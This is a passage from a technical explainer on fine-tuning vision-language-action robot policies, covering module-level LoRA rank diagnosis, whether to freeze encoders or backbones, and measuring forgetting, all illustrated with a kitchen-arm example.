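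The experiment covered OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and three smaller models (SmolVLA, DTP and Octo), the smallest with 93 million parameters. In all five, the same kind of module moved most after a given change:

| What changed | How the simulator changed it | Where the weights moved most |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | warm tint, dark corners, faded colours, image noise | vision encoder |
| Layout | extra objects, partly covered workspace | action head |
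| Objects | new shapes, materials and colours | vision encoder and action head |
| Wording | instructions rephrased by a language model | language backbone |

For a given model and kind of change, the size of the effect varied by a factor of about ten between modules. Syed and colleagues repeated the measurements on CALVIN, including a fifth condition that combined all four changes, and found the same most-affected module in all 25 pairings of model and condition.

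Results from other benchmarks support treating visual changes and wording changes as separate problems. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) ranked several robot policies on both. The top policy on LIBERO-Plus, where most changes are visual, ranked fourth on reworded instructions, and the top policy on reworded instructions ranked third on LIBERO-Plus.

Syed and colleagues didn't test a moved camera or an unfamiliar starting pose, the two changes that lowered performance most in Fei and colleagues' tests. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) changed only the robot's set-up, including camera placement, calibration and timing. Models that normally succeed 93 to 98% of the time averaged 77% under medium disturbances and 51% under the strongest. Training for visual robustness didn't help with calibration or timing faults. An operator who sees a drop in performance should therefore check the camera mount and calibration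 before retraining any module, since fixing those may be enough.

### From ten observations to a set of ranks

Measuring ρ directly requires a separate training run for every module, which doesn't help if the aim is to save training. Syed and colleagues therefore built a diagnostic that estimates ρ before any training. Someone with access to the policy's original training data has to prepare the diagnostic first. The system selects 300 varied observations from a pool of 5,000 past ones and stores a summary of how each module responded to them. It also stores each module's sensitivity, roughly how much small changes to its weights alter the policy's predictions. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the stored data takes up about 250 megabytes.

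At the new site, the procedure is:

1. **Observe.** Collect ten observations, each with its camera images and instruction. Nobody needs to label them with correct actions. The system passes them through the policy without changing its weights.
2. **Compare with the stored features.** For each module, the system computes the centered kernel alignment (CKA) between the old and new features. CKA measures whether the same features tend to rise and fall together in both sets, and equals 1 if the pattern is unchanged. The comparison score is (1 − CKA) times the module's sensitivity, so a module scores high only if its features have changed and it also influences the output.
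3. **Measure the gradient.** For OpenVLA-OFT, the system takes the policy's own predicted action, adds a little random noise, and treats the result as the target. The gradient then shows how strongly each module's weights affect the action on these images. The system divides by the square root of the number of weights, so that large modules don't score high merely because of their size.
4. **Weight the two scores.** A quantity called the gate, w = e^(−d), decides how much the comparison counts. The distance d measures how far the average and spread of a module's features have moved from the stored ones.
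5. **Combine them.** The module's final score is D = w·(comparison score) + (1 − w)·(gradient score).
6. **Assign ranks.** A module with D below 0.1 stays frozen. Any other module gets LoRA matrices of rank 32·D, rounded down, and at least 1.

The gate is necessary because the stored sensitivities come from the old conditions and may no longer apply if a module's features have moved a long way. In that case, the system relies on the gradient instead. However, the gradient measures a module's influence on the action, not its error, so it can be large even for a module that works perfectly well. Two of the models were trained with dropout, a technique that switches off parts of the network at random. For these models, the system also repeats this random switching-off and measures how much the features vary.

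For example, suppose the kitchen arm's vision encoder has a distance of d = 0.5, a comparison score of 0.90 and a gradient score of 0.64. Then w = e^(−0.5) = 0.61, and

D = 0.61 × 0.90 + 0.39 × 0.64 = 0.80

If the language backbone scores 0.05 and the action head 0.40, the ranks are:

| Module | Score | 32 × score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | 0.80 | 25.6 | 25 |
| Language backbone | 0.05 | below the threshold | 0 (frozen) |
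| Action head | 0.40 | 12.8 | 12 |

The scores use a fixed scale, set in advance from the largest values seen on simulated changes. A mild change can therefore give low scores everywhere, so the system trains very little. *RSRA* (2026) also sets LoRA ranks before training, but without computing gradients.

### How well the diagnosis predicts

Syed and colleagues compared the predicted order of the modules with the measured order, using a rank correlation that is 1 when the orders are the same and −1 when they are reversed. The median correlation was 0.91. It was 0.77 when the prediction used only the comparison, 0.82 when it used only the gradient, and 0.87 when it always weighted the two equally. Using a simple distance between average features instead gave 0.40.

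Each of these correlations covers only three to six modules, so they are imprecise. A random ordering of π0's three modules would be right one time in six. Some of the agreement may also come from differences between modules that hardly depend on the change in conditions. Vision encoders scored high and language backbones low in most conditions, and *Study of Training Dynamics for Memory-Constrained Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that the layers with the largest gradients stay much the same from task to task. Syed and colleagues didn't report how well using the same order of modules every time would have done.

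Success rates are a better test of whether the ranks are useful. One alternative is LoRA-SP, the method of Kim, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Capacity Allocation for Vision Language Action Fine-tuning*, which adjusts the ranks during training. Success on LIBERO after all four changes at once, in percent:

| Training | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4 | 25.2 |
| Random ranks | 42.8 | 44.2 |
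| Only the module with the highest measured cost | 56.1 | 58.4 |
| The same rank everywhere | 62.4 | 64.8 |
| LoRA-SP | 67.2 | 71.8 |
| Ranks from the diagnosis | 73.4 | 76.3 |
| Rank 32 everywhere, about twice as many trainable weights | 71.2 | 73.4 |
| All weights | 74.6 | 76.8 |

The rows from random ranks to diagnosed ranks all use about the same number of trainable weights.

The results in the third row contradict the simplest reading of surgical fine-tuning, which is to train only the most affected module. Doing so did worse than spreading the same capacity evenly across the modules, 56.1% compared with 62.4%, even though the experimenters chose the module by measuring how much each one was affected. This was true for all five models. When the lighting, objects, layout and wording have all changed, perfecting the vision encoder doesn't fix the problems in the other modules. Training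 one module might still be enough after a single change, but this comparison doesn't show whether it is.

With about half the trainable weights, the diagnosed ranks also beat a uniform rank of 32, but only by two or three points, which could be chance. They are clearly better only at small budgets. *On the Efficiency of LoRA Fine-Tuning for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Ferchau, Pommer and Axenie, 2026) reports results that fit this, from training π0 on four assembly tasks with a real arm. Rank 32 in both the backbone and the action expert completed 74% of the average task, compared with 76% for full fine-tuning, and giving either part more capacity than the other did not help. However, the vision encoder was trained in full throughout that comparison, so capacity was even only across the other two modules.

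A rank cap of 32 may be too low for a new robot body, such as a different model of arm, though changing the kitchen lamps doesn't create this problem. Kim, Bae and colleagues found that π0 needed a rank of about 128 to match full fine-tuning on an arm absent from its original training data.

### Tests on a real arm

For the physical tests, Syed and colleagues used OpenVLA-OFT on an xArm-7 with one fixed camera and one on the wrist. They recorded 20 demonstrations for each of six changes, trained every method for ten passes over the data, and gave each the same 30 starting positions. For five changes they also tested a second scene without further training. After training under new lighting, for example, the second scene had new lighting and a new background. The table gives successes out of 30 in the training scene, followed by the second scene where there was one:

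| Change | Weights trained after diagnosis | No training | All weights | Rank 32 everywhere | Diagnosed ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 37 million | 5, 1 | 25, 9 | 22, 16 | 27, 23 |
| New object | 60 million | 5, 2 | 24, 8 | 20, 14 | 26, 21 |
| Reworded instruction | 3.1 million | 5, 4 | 22, 11 | 18, 13 | 21, 16 |
| New place to grasp | 60 million | 0, 0 | 11, 2 | 9, 5 | 13, 11 |
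| Several at once | 100 million | 7, 3 | 24, 9 | 22, 12 | 25, 20 |
| Target partly hidden | 32 million | 4 | 19 | 17 | 16 |

Reworded instructions gave the most striking result. The update based on the diagnosis trained rank-3 matrices in the later layers of the language backbone and froze everything else. With 0.04% of the trainable parameters of full fine-tuning, the arm succeeded in 21 of 30 attempts, compared with 22 after full fine-tuning. Spreading about the same number of weights across the whole network limited the matrices to rank 1, and the arm then succeeded seven times, hardly better than the five without training. Thirty attempts can't establish that the small update is as good as full fine-tuning, since a real gap of ten points could easily go unnoticed, but they do show that the location of a few weights can matter a great deal.

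In the second scenes, the diagnosed ranks led to 11 to 23 successes, compared with 2 to 11 for full fine-tuning. Much of this gap may come from the fixed training length. In simulation, full fine-tuning began to overfit after about three passes over the data, but it stayed slightly ahead of the diagnosed ranks when Syed and colleagues scored the best version of each. On the real arm, they had to use the version from the tenth pass for every method. Full fine-tuning might do much better in a new scene if it were stopped earlier. The best competing LoRA-style methods had at most six fewer successes than the diagnosed ranks in the second scenes, and each of these differences could be due to chance.

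No allocation clearly outperformed the others when other objects partly hid the target. The diagnosed ranks led to 16 successes, compared with 19 for both full fine-tuning and AdaLoRA, another method that adjusts ranks during training. The scores were spread across the middle and later layers of the vision encoders rather than concentrated in one place. In the simulated layout change, by contrast, the target stayed visible and the action head mainly had to learn new paths around the clutter. If a cereal box blocks the camera's view of the mug, moving the box out of the way will probably help more than any choice of module.

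### What moving weights do not prove

A large adaptation cost shows that a module's weights moved a long way when it was trained alone, but it doesn't prove that the module caused the failures. A module with many weights may learn to compensate for errors elsewhere, as the block before the damaged last layer did in Lee and colleagues' test. The distance also depends on the learning rate and the length of training. Syed and colleagues acknowledge both problems and offer two checks. Training with ranks based on adaptation costs came within a point or two of full fine-tuning, and modules with higher adaptation costs tended to recover more success when trained alone, with a correlation of 0.87.

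Ferchau and colleagues found that the best rank-32 approximation of the changes made by full fine-tuning captured only about 37% of the squared change in the backbone's main layers and 57% in the action expert's. LoRA at rank 32 still performed about as well as full fine-tuning, so most of the change in those backbone weights seems to have contributed little to the robot's success.

A module can also change a lot even if the actions depend more directly on another one. In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) tracked how training altered the internal features of two VLAs, then blocked parts of the information flow to see what the robot needed. In π0.5, the text features changed most, but blocking the action expert's access to the text made almost no difference on three of four LIBERO task sets, while blocking its access to the images reduced success to nearly zero. In OpenVLA, the visual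 features changed most, but the robot failed completely without access to the text positions. These positions come after the image in OpenVLA's input, so they can carry visual information too, and some of π0.5's language information reaches the actions through the image features. This mixing makes it hard to assign a failure to one module by name.

Even after a correct diagnosis, more than one module may be able to fix the problem. In *Meaning Reaches Object Choice but Not Completion*, Kurihara and Sunamoto (2026) studied GR00T N1.7, a VLA from Nvidia, on a task where the robot must pick up the bowl on the wooden cabinet. With the original words, the robot completed all 50 attempts. When they replaced "wooden cabinet" with words such as "sideboard", it still approached the right bowl in 223 of 250 attempts but completed the task in only 169. They then trained only the connector, a small network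 between the vision-language model and the action generator, on instructions with more varied nouns. The robot then succeeded about 99% of the time with synonyms absent from that training, compared with about 62% when they trained the connector on the original instructions. Copying over the trained weights of the rest of the action generator, without the connector, raised success to about 89%. Neither repair changed the language backbone. The experiment covers one model and one pair of tasks, and only this task needed the repair, but it shows that a problem with wording doesn't always require a change to the language backbone.

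For changes in the scene, *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging* (2025) points to the backbone instead of the vision encoder. It averages a policy's weights from before and after fine-tuning, which helps the policy keep working in unfamiliar scenes. Averaging only the backbone's weights worked about as well as averaging all of them. Both findings can be true, because fitting a policy to new lighting may require changing the vision encoder, while fine-tuning may harm the policy's general abilities mostly through changes to the backbone.

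Research on language models showed early on that this kind of inference can fail. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) located where a model called GPT-J stored 652 facts, then tried to overwrite each fact by editing different layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, because some layers were easier to edit successfully, whatever they stored. Knowing where the fact was stored raised this by only 0.1 percentage points.

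The most direct test is to train each module separately and compare success rates. Syed and colleagues divide OpenVLA-OFT into six modules, and one LoRA run took 20 minutes on a single data-centre graphics card, so six runs would take about two hours. Testing each result 30 times would require 180 attempts, or six days of requests in the kitchen. The diagnosis takes about 90 seconds and requires no attempts, and its main benefit for a single robot is probably the testing time it saves.

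### Diagnosing the kitchen arm

The operator first checks that nobody has bumped the wall camera, then collects ten observations of the counter under the new lamps, with the mugs people now use. These observations should include the reworded instructions that the orchestrator passes to the policy. With the staff's raw requests, the language backbone might score high because of a problem that the orchestrator has already solved.

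Suppose the vision encoder scores 0.80, the language backbone 0.05 and the action head 0.40, as in the worked example. The low language score is consistent with the orchestrator's rewording, and the high vision score is consistent with the lamps. The action head's score is harder to explain by lighting alone. In Syed and colleagues' experiments, the scores for the vision encoder and action head changed together when the objects changed, so the new team may have brought mugs with a different shape.

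The operator can check this without moving the arm by running the diagnostic on ten images of the old mugs under the new lamps and ten of the new mugs under the old lamps. If the action head scores high only with the new mugs, their shape is the more likely cause. Nobody has yet tested whether the diagnostic can separate causes this way, so it would be sensible to also try a few real grasps with each kind of mug. If there are two causes, training only the vision encoder would be a mistake, even though it has the highest score.

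The stored reference could be an obstacle, because the operator has no access to the policy's original training data and would need the developer to supply the reference. The gradient score works without it. In simulation, setting ranks by the gradient score alone led to 68.8% success, compared with 73.4% for the full method and 62.4% for equal ranks.

The ten observations determine only which module to train. Training still needs about 20 demonstrations with correct actions, recorded under the new conditions. *Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution* (2026) avoids demonstrations by using the policy's own earlier action predictions as targets during an attempt, but those predictions are of little use if the policy was already aiming beside the mug. The kitchen operator would do better to spend an afternoon steering the arm through 20 successful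 grasps, with both old and new mugs in different places on the counter. The operator could then check whether the policy has started to overfit by using a few more grasps, recorded at the other end of the counter and kept out of training.

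## Whether to train or freeze the vision encoder, language backbone and action head

Based on the diagnosis for the kitchen arm, most of the trainable weights should go to the vision encoder. Published results conflict on whether to train that module. Some researchers found that freezing it helps, others found that freezing it cuts the success rate by half or more, and a third group did equally well by training only the action side. The operator needs to know which of these results apply to a robot already in service.

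### Three experiments that seem to conflict

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MAPS*, built policies from general vision-language models, which had learned from images and text but had never controlled a robot. Their main test model, MiniVLA-OFT, has the same two vision encoders as the kitchen arm's OpenVLA-OFT, but a language backbone of only 0.5 billion parameters. They trained it on demonstrations of four tabletop tasks, froze different parts each time, and tested it in SimplerEnv. Success rates, in percent:

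| Frozen during training | The four tasks | Unfamiliar scenes and objects |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.5 | 8.9 |
| Both vision encoders | 20.0 | 15.0 |
| DINOv2 only | 30.5 | 33.6 |
| SigLIP only | 31.0 | 29.7 |
| Language backbone | 0.0 | 1.2 |

*VLM4VLA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also started with general vision-language models. It added a small action head to each, trained them on BridgeData V2, a large collection of real demonstrations on a WidowX arm, and ran 24 trials of each of the same four SimplerEnv tasks. Freezing the vision encoder lowered success from 48% to 24% for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, from 47% to 26% for the 7-billion-parameter version, and from 55% to 13% for PaliGemma, the model inside π0. A shortage of trainable weights can't explain the loss, because the larger Qwen model with a frozen encoder still had 7.6 billion weights to train, twice as many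 as the whole smaller model, yet it reached only 26%, compared with 48% for the smaller model trained in full.

Kim, Kim and Gong (2026), in *VLA-ZO*, started instead from policies that could already control a robot, π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT. They moved the simulated camera, gave each policy five demonstrations recorded from the new viewpoint, and tested it on 40 LIBERO tasks, most of them absent from the demonstrations. One version trained small LoRA matrices in the vision encoder, a method called Feature Linear Adaptation. The other trained them only in the action expert. Success rates for π0.5, in percent:

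| Camera shift | No training | Vision encoder (4.71 million weights) | Action expert (1.25 million weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 86.2 | 88.6 | 88.5 |
| Medium | 51.4 | 53.3 | 59.8 |
| Large | 7.2 | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Average | 48.3 | 56.6 | 58.2 |

The 1.6-point difference in the averages is too small to favour either module, since each figure comes from a single training run. The training method may also have helped the action expert. To fit on a robot's own computer, VLA-ZO does without ordinary gradients. It nudges all the trainable weights λ in a random direction z, forwards and then backwards, and compares the errors L:

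gradient ≈ average of [L(λ + εz) − L(λ − εz)] / 2ε · z

The estimate is an average over q random directions. Such estimates get noisier with more trainable weights, so ordinary training might improve the vision encoder more.

Training the action expert alone does save a lot of time, because the computer can process each image through the frozen encoder and backbone once and store the result. This cut training from almost 11 hours to 25 minutes. With four times as many random directions, training took 78 minutes and average success rose to 63.6%. Success rose much less on OpenVLA-OFT, from 49.5% to 52.7% after training the action head and to 51.0% after training the vision encoder.

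### Why the freezing results disagree

The first two experiments both began with general vision-language models, so the starting point can't explain why their results conflict. But a further test by Zhang and colleagues showed that the starting point does matter for an operator. They first taught a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model to predict robot actions, then built a policy from it with the vision encoder frozen. The success rate was 45.7%, compared with 27.6% without the first stage. When the encoder was frozen in the first stage too, the rate was 28.0%, so nearly all of the gain came from training the encoder in that stage. A deployed policy's encoder has already had this kind of training, so freezing it should reduce success less than freezing a general model's encoder. However, both stages used the same demonstrations, so the test doesn't show how well a frozen encoder works at a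 new site.

Judging by the scores, a better explanation is that freezing looked helpful in Huang and colleagues' study because full training had gone badly there. With the vision encoders frozen, their MiniVLA-OFT reached 20%, well within the 13 to 26% range of Zhang and colleagues' models. Full training gave only 13.5% in Huang and colleagues' study, compared with 47 to 55% in Zhang and colleagues'. Huang and colleagues trained on a much narrower set of demonstrations, which may have let the encoder lose general abilities without gaining useful ones. This isn't certain, because the models, action heads and training settings also differed.

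MiniVLA-OFT has two vision encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Its best results came from freezing either one and training the other, so that one kept its general features while the other adapted to the robot. The Qwen models and PaliGemma have only one encoder, so they can't be trained this way. Freezing both MiniVLA-OFT encoders did only slightly better than freezing nothing, and on the four familiar tasks the whole improvement came from putting an eggplant in a basket, where success rose from 2% to 34%.

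Test familiarity explains little of the difference between the two studies' results. Huang and colleagues found that freezing helped on both familiar and unfamiliar SimplerEnv tests. Zhang and colleagues found that it hurt even on CALVIN's unfamiliar fourth desk, where PaliGemma completed an average of 3.5 out of five tasks with everything trained and 0.5 with its encoder frozen.

The two studies froze different parts of the language backbone, so their results don't really conflict. Zhang and colleagues froze only the word embeddings, the table that converts words into numbers, and success changed by three points at most. Huang and colleagues froze all the language layers and had almost no success. Part of that failure probably comes from the way the action head connects to the backbone. *VLA-Adapter* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested several designs with a frozen backbone on LIBERO-Long.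 OpenVLA-OFT's design scored 0%, and VLA-Adapter's own design scored 86.4%. OpenVLA-OFT feeds the backbone blank placeholders where the actions should come out, and only training the backbone can make them useful. VLA-Adapter replaces the placeholders with trainable inputs, so it can learn even when the backbone is frozen. MiniVLA-OFT copies OpenVLA-OFT's action head and probably has the same problem.

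The kitchen arm's backbone has already learned to fill those placeholders, so freezing it during an update shouldn't bring success close to zero. Kim, Kim and Gong froze the same backbone, and success didn't fall that far.

*MAPS* and *VLM4VLA* therefore mainly help a developer who is building a policy. The operator should give more weight to experiments that start from a trained policy, preferably the same one, because results from one trained policy may not hold for another. In *Encoder Winners Do Not Reliably Transfer Across VLA Backbone Scale*, Zeng and She (2026) swapped the vision encoder while keeping the language backbone and action expert frozen. SmolVLA, which has 450 million parameters, predicted recorded actions best with SigLIP, but the larger π0.5 predicted them best with DINOv2 on LIBERO's Spatial tasks. Zeng and She didn't measure task success.

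### How action training damages the other modules

During training, the error in the robot's movements travels backwards through the network. For a weight θ in the backbone, the gradient is

∂L/∂θ = ∂L/∂a · ∂a/∂h · ∂h/∂θ

where a is the action and h the features that the backbone passes to the action expert. The middle term depends on the action expert's own weights. A developer who adds a new expert to a vision-language model starts it with random weights, so at first this term pushes the features in more or less arbitrary directions. Features that connect the word "spoon" with the sight of a spoon may change although nothing was wrong with them.

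Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, give an example in which π0, told to put a spoon in a bin, picked up a piece of trash instead. Their remedy, knowledge insulation, sets the middle term to zero, so that errors from the action expert no longer reach the backbone. The backbone learns from a separate task instead, predicting the same movements as a string of tokens:

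L = L_tokens + L_expert

L_tokens trains the backbone, and L_expert trains only the action expert. The robot uses only the expert's output when it runs, so it doesn't have to generate token strings, which is slow.

Blocking the gradient makes sense only if the backbone has this other way to learn about actions. When Driess and colleagues froze a general backbone, the robot never managed to fold a shirt. With knowledge insulation, each training step took about 20% more computation, but π0 needed 7.5 times as many steps to reach similar performance at clearing a table. Mixing ordinary image and text data into the training also helped the robot follow instructions, even when the gradient wasn't blocked. On a public set of tabletop tasks, knowledge insulation scored 0.55 and π0 scored 0.49, each ± 0.09, so the difference was within the margin of error.

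The method is still in use. *LabVLA* (2026) applies it to a laboratory robot so that the backbone can still recognize rare instruments. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes the method as a response to the damage done by untrained action experts.

Keeping the existing action head reduces this danger because its weights are no longer random. The remaining risk comes from narrow data. If the network trains on only twenty recordings of mugs, nothing in that data preserves its ability to handle spoons, and any trainable module can drift. Replacing the action head with a new one would bring back the original problem.

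### Limiting each module instead of freezing it

Huang and colleagues' own method, MAPS, lets every module change but holds some closer to their original weights. After an ordinary training step has produced new weights θ̃, it can pull them part of the way back:

θ_new = θ̃ − λ_k · r · (θ̃ − θ₀)

Here θ₀ is the original weights and r is the share of the current distance from θ₀ that the latest step added. The strength λ_k is highest for the first vision layer and falls in equal steps to zero at the last language layer. New parts such as the action head have no original knowledge to preserve, so they train without this constraint. The pull toward θ₀ applies only when the gradient indicates that moving back would also reduce the training error.

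Suppose a step takes a layer's weights from a distance of 10 to 10.5. Then r = 0.5/10.5, or about 0.048. With λ_k = 0.5, the pull brings the distance back to 10.25, which cancels half of the increase. With λ_k = 0, the distance stays at 10.5.

MAPS raised MiniVLA-OFT's success rate from 13.5% to 30.0% on the familiar SimplerEnv tasks and from 8.9% to 35.8% on the unfamiliar ones. Freezing DINOv2 alone did about as well, at 30.5% and 33.6%. MiniVLA-VQ, a version of the same model with a different action format, reached 44.0% and 32.9% with full training, and MAPS barely changed those results (42.5% and 34.4%). This is further evidence that protecting the vision encoders helps most when full training works poorly.

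The results on a real Franka arm were better. After training on 600 demonstrations of four tasks, the arm succeeded in 29 of 40 attempts with MAPS and 16 with ordinary training. When objects or positions changed, it succeeded in 21 with MAPS and 9 with ordinary training. Huang and colleagues measured distance from a general vision-language model. An operator could instead measure it from the deployed policy, which would also discourage changes to working skills, but their experiments didn't test this.

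### Training twenty attention heads

A module is still a large unit. Mitra, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Models via Few-Shot Demonstrations*, select much smaller parts. Each layer of a language backbone contains several attention heads, which decide what information to combine from different positions in the input. The backbone of π0 and π0.5 has 18 layers with eight heads each, or 144 in total. The method, Robotic Steering, picks 20 of them for a given task:

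1. Record 20 demonstrations and run them through the policy without changing its weights.
2. For each head, take its output at one moment and find the moments in other demonstrations where its output was most similar.
3. Average the actions at those moments and compare the result with the action the demonstrator really took.
4. Keep the 20 heads with the smallest errors.

A head that groups together moments calling for the same movement probably carries information the task needs. The search takes about 12 seconds once the heads' outputs are stored. Training then changes part of each selected head, along with the feed-forward layers that process the heads' output. Everything else stays frozen, including the vision encoder and action expert.

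Mitra and colleagues tested the method on a real Franka arm, with 40 attempts at each of five tasks. With this method, π0 succeeded 69.5% of the time on average, compared with 53% after a broader LoRA-based update that trained over 20 times as many weights. For π0.5, the rates were 68.5% and 61.5%. Both policies had already learned from a large robot dataset, so this result is relevant to a deployed arm.

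The narrower update also carried over somewhat better to other conditions, although neither update made the arm reliable when the objects changed. After learning to put a marker in a mug, π0.5 picked up a mug, which it hadn't practised, in 65% of attempts with the narrower update and 42.5% with the broader one. With markers of a different shape, success at the original task fell to 37.5% with the narrower update and 22.5% with the broader one.

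Training the feed-forward layers seems to account for much of the method's success. When only the attention heads were trainable, success at the marker task was 10%, compared with 80% for the full method. The choice of heads also mattered, since selecting those whose disruption most harmed the policy's predictions gave only 15%. As Hase and colleagues found with facts in language models, the parts a network currently relies on aren't necessarily the best ones to train.

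### Starting with the action expert

*Z-1* (2026), from the Zioneer Robot Team, offers a simple rule for deciding when to go beyond the action expert. The team first trained all of π0.5 on demonstrations of household tasks in RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen. They then improved it by reinforcement learning, one task at a time. By default, this second stage trains only the action expert. The team adds the backbone and vision encoder if

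- success was low after the demonstrations,
- early training of the action expert brings little progress, or
- the recorded failures point to perception, such as reaching for the wrong place.

Turning on the stove met these conditions because the robot has to locate a small knob precisely. Training the whole policy gave a higher success rate throughout training than training only the action expert. The final policy turned on the stove in 56.2% of attempts, up from 37.5% after training on the demonstrations.

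This is weak evidence for a general rule. The comparison covers one task, and the average gain over 24 tasks, from 67.4% to 80.6%, also reflects changes to the rewards and to how the team collected attempts. The team had also trained the vision encoder and backbone on the same scenes before freezing them. The kitchen arm has never trained under its new lamps, so its encoder may need training sooner.

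The hardest part is recognizing a perception failure. When a gripper closes beside a mug, the policy may have located the mug wrongly, or located it correctly and moved the gripper badly. Even a real change in perception doesn't always require training the encoder, as the camera experiments show. *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* (2025), which introduced Feature Linear Adaptation, treats camera failures as a mismatch between the visual features and those the rest of the policy was trained to use. One of its tests multiplies each feature by a learned number and adds another, applying the same correction across the whole image, while the rest of the policy stays frozen. But if the mug's position is still present in the distorted features, the action expert can also learn to use those features.

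When Kim, Kim and Gong changed the lighting and moved the camera, training the action expert raised success from 49.0% to 58.4%, while training the vision encoder raised it only to 52.4%. With a blurred camera image instead, training the vision encoder did slightly better, at 53.0% compared with 51.1% for the action expert. Blur destroys detail that no later module can fully recover. The lighting result conflicts with the adaptation-cost diagnostic, which points to the vision encoder after a change in appearance, although the simultaneous camera shift makes the two hard to compare.

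### When the orchestrator falls behind

Updating the policy can also create problems in a module that nobody retrained. An orchestrator's notes and habits come from experience with the old policy, so it may keep avoiding a grasp that now works or keep using a command that no longer does. ROBO-COP addresses the needless avoidance by marking old advice against the policy as unverified. In Cai and colleagues' undo tests, the updated policy did about 11 points worse when the orchestrator kept its original guidance.

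In the kitchen, the demonstrations should include the orchestrator's reworded requests, like the observations used for the diagnosis. After the update, the operator should recheck any note about retries or difficult mugs. For instance, a rule to back off after every missed grasp might now interrupt an arm that is about to succeed.

### From symptom to module

These results don't change the diagnosis for the kitchen arm. Training only the action side worked well for π0.5 but gained only three points on OpenVLA-OFT, the model the arm uses. The new mugs are another reason to train both the vision encoder and the action head. LoRA at the diagnosed ranks does this while leaving the language backbone frozen.

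The operator could still train a second version, changing only the action head and using the same 20 demonstrations, and test both on real grasps. If they do equally well, the second version is safer because it leaves the vision encoder unchanged, so fewer of the arm's other skills depend on what changed.

The table below combines these results with those of Syed and colleagues and other experiments described earlier. No row has strong evidence, because most of the experiments used simulation or a single robot.

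| Symptom | Try first | Then train | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses objects under new light or colours | restoring the old lighting | vision encoder, with some capacity in the action head | Moderate: five simulated models and one real arm, but the action expert did better when the camera had moved too |
| Misses everything after someone moved the camera | the camera mount and calibration | action expert or vision encoder | Moderate for π0.5, weak for OpenVLA-OFT: one simulated study |
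| Fails with objects of a new shape | the old objects, to confirm the cause | vision encoder and action head together | Moderate: five simulated models and one real arm |
| Collides with or avoids new clutter badly | clearing the counter | action head | Weak to moderate: simulation only, and no clear winner on a real arm when the target was partly hidden |
| Fails only with new wording | having the orchestrator reword requests | language backbone, or the connector in GR00T | Moderate: one real arm and five simulated models, with one exception |
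| Reaches the right object but handles it clumsily | a scripted retreat and retry | action expert or head | Moderate: a real fleet improved this way, without a comparison of modules |
| Keeps reaching for the wrong place after action-only training | checking the camera's view | vision encoder and language backbone as well | Weak: one simulated task |
| Has to learn a new task from about 20 demonstrations | a program or direct control by the orchestrator | selected attention heads and their feed-forward layers | Moderate: five tasks on one real arm |
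| Orchestrator avoids or misuses a skill that has changed | reviewing its notes | nothing in the policy | Weak: one simulated system |
| Several of these at once | separating the causes | all affected modules, with ranks from the diagnostic | Moderate: five simulated models and one real arm |

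## Adding skills without losing earlier ones

The kitchen arm's twenty new recordings show only mugs, so training on them alone could make it lose other skills, such as sorting spoons or wiping the counter. The risk recurs whenever the arm learns something new. How much earlier skill an update erases depends mostly on the training method and on whether the training data include old tasks.

### Measuring forgetting and transfer

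Suppose an arm learns three tasks in sequence, and the operator tests all three after each round of training. Success rates, in percent:

| Trained so far | Mugs | Spoons | Wiping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| Mugs | 80 | 30 | 10 |
| Mugs, spoons | 70 | 75 | 20 |
| Mugs, spoons, wiping | 60 | 70 | 85 |

Let S_{i,j} be the success rate on task j after training on the first i of T tasks. Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, define

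forgetting = Σ_{j=1}^{T−1} (S_{j,j} − S_{T,j}) / (T − 1)

forward transfer = Σ_{j=2}^{T} (S_{j−1,j} − S_{0,j}) / (T − 1)

Forgetting is the average drop in success on each task from just after the arm learns it to the end of training. Here it is ((80 − 60) + (75 − 70)) / 2 = 12.5 points. Forward transfer measures how much earlier training helps with a task the arm hasn't practised yet. Here it is ((30 − 20) + (20 − 10)) / 2 = 10 points.

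Other papers use the same names for different calculations, so figures from different papers are only roughly comparable. The LIBERO formula for forgetting also counts the intermediate tests and the last task, which gives 6.7 points for this table. Some papers define forward transfer as the success rate on each task just after learning it, which would be 80% here.

A low forgetting score can also mean that the policy never learned much. Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*, trained a π0 network from random weights and measured no forgetting on LIBERO's Spatial tasks. Its success rate there was 53%, compared with 89% for the pretrained π0.

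### One task after another in simulation

Older research on small networks found that learning tasks in sequence erases earlier skills. Hu, Shim and colleagues tested whether this also happens to large VLAs. They used OpenVLA-OFT on three LIBERO task sets, π0 on RoboCasa, and OpenVLA on ManiSkill, another simulator. Each model first learned from enough demonstrations to succeed some of the time, then practised four or five tasks in turn without returning to earlier ones.

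The models learned by reinforcement learning, with LoRA at rank 32 in the main tests. The algorithm, GRPO, makes eight attempts from the same starting point and gives each one the advantage

A = (R − average R) / (standard deviation of R)

where R is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If two of the eight attempts succeed, each success gets +1.73 and each failure −0.58.

Hu, Shim and colleagues compared this with six methods designed to prevent forgetting, and with training on all the tasks together. The table gives averages over the three LIBERO sets, with success rates in percent and forgetting in points:

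| Method | Protection for old skills | Final success | Forgetting | Success on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 65.2 | | 51.5 |
| One task after another | none | 88.1 | −0.4 | 56.4 |
| Dynamic weight expansion | a separate LoRA adapter for each task | 86.8 | 0.0 | 51.5 |
| Expert replay | stored demonstrations | 85.9 | 1.6 | 53.0 |
| Dark experience replay | stored outputs of the earlier policy | 83.4 | 2.1 | 54.9 |
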